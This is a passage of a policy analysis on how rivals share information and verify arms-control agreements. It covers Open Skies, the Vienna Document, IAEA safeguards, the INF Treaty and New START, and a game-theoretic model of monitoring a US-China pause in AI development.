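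Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed that assumption, and their model includes the earlier one as the special case in which m is infinite. Real research involves luck, so the original warning applies best to a race near its end, when everyone knows how to finish and a few weeks may decide the winner.

### From the models to a disclosure policy

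Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical races. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that a close rival was ahead and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival raced to match it. Most states without nuclear weapons can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. The missile gap was large but stayed hidden, and it caused a dangerous build-up.

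These cases fit the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations and each has other explanations. For example, states that give up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also get help with civilian nuclear technology. The missile gap fits least well, because the American build-up continued after satellites had revealed how many missiles the Soviet Union really had. This weakens the suggestion by Emery-Xu and colleagues that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing those numbers.

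News of a large gap in capabilities calms rivals, but publishing capabilities only when the gap is large does not work for long. If a referee promised to announce large gaps and keep quiet about small ones, both sides would take silence to mean that they were close. The parties have to choose a disclosure rule before they know the gap and judge it by its average effect, which is the basis for comparison in the model.

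Another problem with voluntary disclosure is that people can lie. Khrushchev boasted about missiles partly in the hope that the United States would give up the race. The Americans could not see the true gap, so they took more risks to catch up, as the model predicts for a state that believes it is weak.

The model also leaves out agreements. Two close rivals who can bargain may need to know each other's capabilities before they can settle on a joint limit, so knowledge that would otherwise have led them to race could help them stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work. Until someone has modelled it, their result is a reason for caution about publishing information about capabilities in a decisive race with no agreement in sight, but a much weaker objection to exchanging that information as part of a deal.

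Safety methods are a better candidate for publication. Suppose a new method halves the performance that a state gives up for each unit of safety. Two equal rivals with m at 10 would then each raise their safety from 0.22 to 0.44, and the chance of disaster would fall from 78% to 56%. Revealing capabilities does the most damage in this same race. The benefit shrinks if the method also makes the technology more powerful and helps the laggard more than the leader, which narrows the gap between them.

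### Open Skies

European states and their North American allies have tried mutual disclosure on a large scale, and the results show problems that the models leave out. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Soviet leaders rejected the idea as spying. The Soviet Union kept far more secret than the United States, including the weakness of some of its forces, so it probably had more to lose from disclosure.

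President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, thought such a scheme would reduce the risk of "inadvertent war". The treaty entered into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

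Members of the Open Skies Treaty could fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory at short notice. A host could restrict a flight because of weather or safety but could not declare any site off limits. The yearly quota was 42 flights for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 or fewer for each other member. VOV World's *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty* reports that when Russia left, its foreign ministry counted 1,580 flights under the treaty. Russia had made 646 of them, and 449 had passed over Russian territory.

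Some members learned much more from the flights than others did. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, explains that most members had little or no access to spy satellites, so the flights gave smaller European states their own means of checking what a neighbour was doing. The United States had satellites that often took pictures at least as good as those from the flights. When the members completed their thousandth flight, the State Department said the teams had "built confidence with each other". That is plausible for people who fly together, but neither the statement nor the number of flights shows that governments became less afraid.

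The treaty declined through many disputes. In 2014 Russia set a 500 km limit on flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, saying that a Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft. It also barred flights within 10 km of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty allowed this restriction along borders with non-members, and Russia considered the two regions independent states. Georgia responded by banning Russian flights, and because of the dispute the members could not agree on quotas for 2018, so no regular flights took place that year. Meanwhile, the United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii.

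None of these restrictions hid very much. In its public reports from 2005 to 2017, the United States raised serious concerns about Russian compliance but did not formally find a violation. It found one in the report for 2018, the first that Trump's administration drafted in full. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of 505 km over Kaliningrad, but the United States left the treaty that November.

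Both sides also came to fear what the other would do with the pictures. The Trump administration said Russia had used its flights to pick out critical infrastructure as targets, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Russia worried about where its data would go once the United States had left, and it demanded a written promise that the remaining members would not pass pictures of Russia to Washington, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum, and Russia left in December 2021.

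The treaty still operates among the other 32 members. In August or September 2026, Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced that a Romanian aircraft would photograph the country between 7 and 11 September (RTV Slon, *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*, 2026). But nearly a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over one another. The members can still observe states that few of them fear, but they can no longer observe Russia, which worries them most.

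### Advance notice of military exercises

An army on exercise looks much like an army preparing to attack, and sometimes an exercise is part of the preparation. Warsaw Pact troops held exercises in Czechoslovakia weeks before they invaded it in August 1968. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states agreed to give at least 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers if it involved at least 17,000 troops. A state with doubts could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in 1987.

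The Vienna Document replaced and extended these rules in 1990. Every year its members exchange details of their forces and defence budgets, and they can visit units to check the figures. It covers the whole of Europe, and its 57 members all belong to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It binds them politically but not legally.

Members can also ask one another to explain unusual military activity. Ukraine did so in 2021 as Russian forces gathered near its border. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023), Russia refused to answer and said it had no obligation to, although it accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In early 2022 Russia stopped hosting inspections, citing COVID-19. It launched its full-scale invasion that February.

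The document could not have prevented that war, because notice rules protect states that might misread an innocent exercise, and Ukraine had not misread anything. The rules did give other governments some extra evidence, because a refusal to explain means more when a state has promised to explain. If a greedy government would refuse 90% of the time and a security seeker 30%, a refusal raises the probability of greed from 50% to 75%.

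The exchange of data then broke down because of the war. The Czech Republic suspended its obligations to Russia in July 2022, and Ukraine announced in November that it would not share its figures. In March 2023 Russia confirmed that it would not supply its own, and a Russian official told the news agency TASS that Ukraine's army might use them. Whatever Russia's other motives, that worry was reasonable, because sharing military data with a battlefield enemy can get soldiers killed.

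The Vienna Document had been in trouble for years before the war. Its members had agreed to reissue it at least every five years (OSCE Magazine, 2012), but they have not fully revised it since 2011. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, attributes the deadlock to conditions that Russia attached to any update. The members did start to carry out four changes outside the text, including one on notice of smaller military activities.

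In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed replacing the exchange of old data with a shared picture of current events, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). Such a picture would give better warning of an attack than a yearly list does, but it would also give better targeting information. The objections that helped end the earlier exchanges would therefore be harder to answer.

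### Choosing the audience

A party can disclose information without publishing it. Publication reaches every rival, including those outside any bargain. A private exchange reaches fewer people, but the recipient may pass the information on, as Russia feared NATO members would. A trusted third party, such as an outside auditor, can examine secret records and report only a conclusion.

Evidence about how AI developers would use these options is thin. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which people act as governments and technology companies racing to develop AI. The players running companies tended to stress safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally. Theft of research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, was one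 of the most common events. The findings rest on what three organisers concluded from running the game, and players risk nothing by cheating, so the findings are weak evidence of how often real companies would deceive anyone. Still, they suggest that someone outside a company should check its claims about safety, and that no plan should depend on a secret staying secret for long.

A country's or company's total computing power is a rough guide to its capability. In a very decisive race, publishing this total could alarm close rivals. But large data centres are hard to hide, so keeping the total secret gains little and leads rivals to overestimate it.

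Sharing plans in advance is riskier for companies than for armies. An army that hears of a neighbour's exercise has no reason to bring forward its own, but a developer that hears of a competitor's release date may shorten its safety tests to release first. Competition law can also forbid companies from exchanging such plans directly, so it is better for them to share release plans with a third party than with each other until the date is firm.

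Doctrine matters mostly to states, though a developer's policy on military customers plays a similar role. A government can publish limits on how it will use AI without revealing its war plans. It can also privately explain an action that looks more hostile than it is, as in the disputes over Taiwan.

The table applies these judgements to a race in which small leads are not yet decisive. If small leads become decisive and the rivals have no agreement, they should give detailed compute figures and capability results only to the third party.

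| Information | Publish | Give to a trusted third party | Exchange privately | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute totals | Yearly totals for a country or company | Chip counts by site and the size of the largest training runs | Plans for very large new sites, between governments | Network layouts and security arrangements |
| Capability results | Scores on standard tests, and whether a model has passed an agreed danger level | Full results of dangerous-capability tests | Overall standing, if both sides agreed to the exchange before knowing the result | Methods that would let a rival copy the result |
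| Safety research | Methods that make care cheaper, including failed attempts | Methods that also make a model much more capable | Weaknesses that a rival's systems probably share | Working instructions for defeating safeguards |
| Doctrine | Limits on use, and who can authorise exceptions | Evidence that orders and training match the published limits | Explanations of exercises or deployments that look hostile | Targets and operational plans |
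| Release plans | Firm dates, and the safety tests a model must pass first | Provisional dates, delays and failed tests | Notice, between governments, of a military deployment that a rival could mistake for an attack | Provisional dates, from direct competitors |

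## Deciding how much inspection is enough

A government that has agreed limits with a rival must decide how closely to check them. It cannot examine everything all the time, and checking too little encourages cheating. Inspection is adequate if it makes detection likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk, and early enough for the government to respond.

### How likely detection has to be

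Suppose a party gains G if it cheats undetected and loses C if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the probability of detection is d, cheating brings (1 − d)G − dC on average. Compliance is at least as good when

d ≥ G / (G + C).

If G is 4 and C is 6, inspectors need a 40% chance of catching a violation. They could miss more than half of all violations and still leave no incentive to cheat.

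C is mostly the harm a violator suffers from the other side's response to detection, such as sanctions or a renewed build-up. If that response were weak and C were only 1, inspectors would need to catch 80% of violations. A larger gain from cheating also raises the requirement. With C back at 6, a gain of 24 again requires inspectors to catch 80%. A technology that could bring dominance would therefore need much closer inspection than one that could bring only a small advantage, unless the response to violations was correspondingly severe.

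What matters is how the potential cheat values G and C, and inspectors can only estimate that.

### How many sites to inspect

Suppose a country declares 50 sites, 5 of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 5 sites chosen at random. The chance that they miss every violation is

45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × 42/47 × 41/46 = 0.58,

so they have a 42% chance of finding at least one. This is just enough to deter in the first example, whereas four visits would give only 35%. If only one site is in violation, each visit adds just two percentage points, and reaching 40% takes 20 visits.

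| Chance of detection | Visits needed if 5 of 50 sites are in violation | Visits needed if 1 of 50 is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 10 |
| 40% | 5 | 20 |
| 90% | 18 | 45 |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit the right site. If they recognised it only half the time, they would need 40 visits for a 40% chance of catching a single violation. The figures also assume that the host does not know in advance which sites the inspectors will choose, because a host that knew could move the forbidden work elsewhere.

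Inspections of declared sites detect nothing at undeclared ones. A country that wants to cheat will choose the place where detection is least likely, so extra visits to declared sites achieve little once a secret site is safer for the cheater. Arms control regimes therefore also use satellites, intelligence and challenge inspections, which are visits to places that another party finds suspicious. If satellites and intelligence had a 50% chance of locating a secret site in time, and a challenge inspection then had an 80% chance of confirming the violation, the overall chance of finding and confirming it would be 40%.

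Routine inspections are still useful because they force a cheat to build a second, hidden set of facilities. That costs more than misusing the declared ones, and other governments may notice the construction.

### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their promises to use nuclear material peacefully. It says these checks, which it calls safeguards, deter states "through the risk of early detection". To plan them, it has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice the loss.

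A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The *conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. The table gives both from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
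|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for most other forms | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for most other forms | One month |
| Either material in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

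The goals are meant to leave other states a *response window*, the time between discovering a violation and when the violator's gain can no longer be undone. If a state needs three months to convert its material and inspectors come on one random day a year, they have a 25% chance of arriving before it finishes. Material closer to weapon form takes less time to convert, so it needs more frequent inspection.

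For the most dangerous material, the one-month goal is much longer than the conversion time. A state with plutonium metal could finish its weapon components within ten days, though it would still have to assemble the weapon, which the conversion time excludes. The estimates also assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, which many states have not.

Critics also dispute the quantities. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, argues that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If so, a state could make a bomb from a diversion too small to count as significant, such as about 1 kg of plutonium.

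#### Detection rates and false alarms

The 2001 glossary sets two standard probabilities of detection, 90% and 20%, for inspections that compare a plant's records with measurements of its material. Under the deterrence condition, a 20% chance of detection is enough if a state would lose at least four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating. A 90% chance is enough even if the gain is nine times the loss.

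Measurement errors also lead inspectors to conclude sometimes that material is missing when it is not. The agency usually keeps the probability of such a false alarm at 5% or less. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks and a state has diverted material in 10 of them. With a 90% chance of detection and a 5% false alarm rate, they would find 9 diversions but also raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of alarms would be real. The agency therefore looks for an innocent explanation before concluding that material is missing. A rival that retaliated after every alarm would usually be punishing a state that had diverted nothing.

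The agency does not always meet its own goals. In 2000, it fully met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with material directly usable in weapons, and its timeliness goals at 85%, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017). Missing a goal means that inspectors did too little to draw a firm conclusion, not that material had disappeared.

#### Iraq and North Korea

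Iraq ran an extensive secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991, some of it close to nuclear sites that the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting. The world learned of it only after the war, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Inspectors had concentrated on the material that Iraq declared and did not notice the undeclared work nearby.

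The agency did better in North Korea. In 1992 its investigations showed that the government was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. North Korea still tested a bomb fourteen years later, in 2006, so the failure was in the response to what the agency had found.

After Iraq, the agency put more effort into finding undeclared activity. In 1997 it adopted a model for additional agreements under which states supply more information and give inspectors wider access. If a state has accepted these terms and the agency finds no sign of diversion or secret work, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency first drew this conclusion in 1999, and it provides credible assurance but not certainty.

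### Missiles, quotas and factory gates

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A total ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single banned missile in service proves a violation.

The treaty took effect in June 1988, and the two sides destroyed the missiles over the next three years. Until 2001, each side could make short-notice inspections of the other's declared sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

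Each side could also keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one missile factory in the other country. The Americans watched Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets watched Magna in Utah. Votkinsk made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but which was hard to distinguish from the banned SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told the two apart with instruments that measured neutrons from the warheads. Watching a factory gate is often better than sampling bases, since every missile has to leave the factory before an army can hide it, but it gives no protection against a second, secret factory.

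The treaty failed long after these inspections had ended. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials said Russia had deployed the missile by 2017, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had detected the violation without inspectors, but no American response reversed it.

#### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), each country could have 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty relied on each side notifying the other before a new missile left the plant, rather than on permanent factory monitoring.

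In up to ten inspections a year, inspectors could choose a missile and compare its warhead count with the declared number. Suppose a country with 400 missiles secretly adds one warhead to each of 40, and inspectors check ten missiles at random. They have about a 66% chance of finding a discrepancy. If the country cheats on only four missiles, the chance falls to about 10%, but four extra warheads would hardly matter beside 1,550. A small quota worked because a violation large enough to matter would also be fairly easy to find. This is not true of a state's first bomb, for which one hidden site might be enough.

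Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and both countries then relied largely on their own intelligence. In its compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States said that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it "by a small number". Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries, so without inspectors the United States could not tell whether Russia had slightly exceeded the limit.

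#### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did too. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

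Each side's restraint therefore depends on conduct that the other can see only in part. Either country can add warheads to missiles it already has. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned that Russia could do so faster if the United States began an expansion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) adds that the loss of regular data exchanges and of the treaty's consultative commission encourages both sides to plan for the worst.

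The Trump administration wants a new agreement that includes China. Its arms control chief, Thomas DiNanno, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL (2026). China says that the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger, should make cuts first. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reports that the Kremlin was still calling for urgent talks in October.

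The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen in November. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This shared principle does not commit them to limits or inspections.

### An AI pause with a shrinking response window

The IAEA can set fixed timeliness goals because the time needed to convert plutonium changes little from year to year. This may not be possible for a pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable and continue their safety research, while their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that cheated later in the pause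 would close it faster because it would have more chips.

A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. This is twice its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that help fades as the gap closes. If it began cheating two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. Gan calls this catch-up time the response window, so the window opens when the cheating starts rather than when the leader discovers it. The leader has to detect the violation and restart its own programme before the window closes.

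#### Where the 18.9 months come from

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, which is 0.7 more than it gets by complying. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes racing, and the cheating country gets 1, which is 1.5 less than it gets by complying. The deterrence condition therefore requires a detection probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

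Detection also has to happen within the window. If monitoring of a cheat produces an average of m findings a month, the probability of at least one within w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

For this to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. A 12-month window requires at least one finding every 31 months on average, and a shorter window requires more frequent findings.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters, in months | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
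|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Each country pays 27m for monitoring, where m is the number of findings per month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to it than a race, so the most it will pay for is one finding every 18 months. Deterrence requires more frequent findings than that once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

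Doubling the cost means that each country will pay for only one finding every 36 months. Deterring cheating requires one every 31 months even on the first day, so cooperation is impossible from the start. Halving the cost keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8 of the planned 36. Gan's game stops applying then because a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, so cooperation does not necessarily break down at that point.

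#### What the result depends on

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The response takes two months to put into effect | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's time to detect a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

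Growing computing power shrinks the window, so a cap on new chips would slow or stop the shrinking. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and he says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Small changes in the payoffs matter a good deal. If successful cheating were worth 4 instead of 3.2, inspectors would need a 50% chance of detection, and by the same formulas cooperation would not be worthwhile even on the first day.

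Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In his calibration, the leader would restart after 36 months and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that achievement mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. His example therefore fits a world in which even a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

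The model assumes that inspection findings are always true and public, but real inspectors would raise false alarms, and governments would argue about them. In the model, both countries may also race even when cooperation is possible, so it shows when an agreement could hold but not that it would.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan's separate simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, compared with the 40% he assumes in the game. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. A more dangerous race gives countries more reason to agree on a pause, but it can also leave them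 without a believable response to cheating.

Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It omits the security cost of transparency, which is the danger that inspectors will learn secrets that help a rival. If the security cost were as large as the resource cost, the total would double and cooperation would never begin. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore probably too optimistic for inspections that reach deep into AI laboratories, though less revealing methods would reduce the problem.

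The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan's model suggests that a fixed inspection standard would protect such a pause poorly, though it does not prove that the pause would fail. A rule requiring inspectors to detect violations within a year would be adequate at the start. But if a follower began cheating in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader, even though the inspectors had met the rule.

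#### Deterrence is not prevention

Gan's example requires a 32% chance of detecting cheating, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That is acceptable only if the country is deterred from cheating. A government might want any attempt to succeed at most 10% of the time, in case it has misjudged its rival. That would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

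A government should therefore ask how confident it is in its estimates of the rival's G and C. If those estimates might be badly wrong, 40% is too low a target in the sampling example too.

### Compliance and aims

Inspectors can show that a country is keeping an agreement, but not why. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the IAEA's system into a state's undertakings, the technical means of checking them, and the resulting findings and conclusions. None of these concerns the state's motives. The agency's analysis of how a state could acquire material for a bomb "does not involve judgements about a State's intention", according to its 2022 glossary.

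A security seeker can show restraint without knowing what its rival wants, as long as the rival is likely enough to comply. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is greedy, and its trust threshold is 20%. Without inspection, it would race. If inspection deters four out of five greedy rivals from cheating, and security seekers comply, the chance that the rival races is only 10%, which is low enough for the security seeker to show restraint.

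This also explains how inspection can help in a prisoner's dilemma, such as Gan's game without monitoring. Once each country expects the other to discover cheating in time and respond, cheating is no longer the better choice, even though neither country's aims have changed.

But a long record of compliance is weak evidence about a rival's aims. In the same example, a clean record lowers the probability that the rival is greedy only from 50% to 44%, because most greedy rivals comply too. If inspection deterred all of them, the record would be no evidence at all. The original fear can then return as soon as inspections end, even after years without cheating.

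Compliance is also less reassuring when an agreement permits a great deal. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice. If it holds only low-enriched uranium, it needs another three to twelve months to make weapon components. If it has lawfully stockpiled highly enriched uranium, it may need a few days or weeks, which leaves its neighbours very little time to respond even if inspectors have accurately reported that it kept every rule.

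## Admitting inspectors without exposing secrets

A government that is keeping an agreement may still refuse inspectors, because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as the layout of a base, the number of legal missiles on it or the guards who protect the president. A rival could use these secrets in an attack or in the race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons.

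### Enough access, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. Inspection must deter cheating but reveal so little that the inspecting state still does better by keeping the deal than by attacking or building up its own forces. A deal is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

A simplified example shows how inspections that deter violations can also make an attack more attractive. Suppose peace under a deal is worth 10 in total to the two states, and the inspected state could get 5 by expelling the inspectors and arming. The deal must then give the inspected state at least 5, which leaves at most 5 for the inspecting state. Deterrence requires a 40% chance of detecting a violation, but the inspecting state's own intelligence services provide only 20%, so inspectors need enough access to make up the difference. With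 only its own intelligence, the inspecting state would value an attack at 3. If the inspectors' access raises that value above 5, the inspecting state would prefer attacking to any deal the inspected state would keep.

| Rise in the value of an attack for every 10 points of extra detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest safe level of detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
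| 0 | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| 1.5 | 40% | 33% | No |

In the last row, both states would gain from a deal, but any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would make an attack too tempting. Instruments that reveal less could solve this, as could a stronger response to cheating that lowered the required 40% to below 33%. If satellites and spies alone could reach 40%, the states would not need inspectors.

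In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would gain nothing by cheating that it could not have gained by arming openly without a deal. But Coe and Vaynman assume that inspection costs are negligible, which is too optimistic if monitoring is as expensive as in Gan's model of an AI pause.

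### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the naval treaties of Washington and London limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report it long before it sailed. The same powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch to military work quickly, so limits would have needed inspectors.

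Britain resisted such inspections largely to hide how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help against a German attack.

The negotiations over medium-range missiles in the 1980s show how changing the inspection method can help rivals reach an agreement. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. The Americans then proposed intrusive inspections of a single missile factory, using a sensor that could identify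 a banned missile without revealing the design of the legal ones. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

### Other reasons why arms control fails

The INF case also raises a problem for the theory. Soviet factories held similar secrets throughout the negotiations, but Soviet leaders changed their minds about how much those secrets mattered. If scholars judged the danger of exposure only by whether a government refused inspectors, the theory could explain any refusal after the fact. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by quoting officials who described the danger during the talks. They also note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in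 very large races, but it did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

Sceptics of arms control put more weight on hostile aims than on misread intentions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile governments will not limit weapons their plans depend on, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. The second objection is harder to answer, because good monitoring can deter hostile governments too, but only if violations bring a response.

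States may also want something other than mutual restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage over a rival as one of three historical aims of negotiations, alongside disarmament and stability. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. This does not address the worry, described in Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, that a government that looks eager for arms control will have to make concessions in other disputes to get it. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

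### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to be sure of compliance. If the technology is embedded throughout the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will also see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

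| | Few uses | Embedded throughout the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles since about 1970 | Satellites or restricted inspections may be enough, as with warships and tanks |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Intrusive inspections are necessary but tolerable, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone" for arms control, as with anti-satellite weapons and AI |

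Nuclear inspectors need close access because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. States accept this access partly because an inspector in a nuclear plant learns very little about their tanks and aircraft.

#### A favourable case: long-range missiles

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both military and civilian sites, and the Soviet Union refused.

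By the early 1970s, missiles looked different from space rockets. The United States and the Soviet Union had put missiles in underground silos at remote bases, while their space programmes launched larger, liquid-fuelled rockets from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspectors, and the SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change mainly to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that both countries had chosen to deploy missiles differently from space rockets. Both probably mattered, since sharper satellite photographs help only if missiles and space rockets look different.

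#### An unfavourable case: anti-satellite weapons

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. In talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. The Americans suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons.

Inspecting spacecraft might have settled some of these doubts, but both countries' armed forces relied on satellites for navigation and intelligence, and companies were beginning to use them. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could disclose too much about American systems. The first talks had already stalled over what counted as a weapon when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended them.

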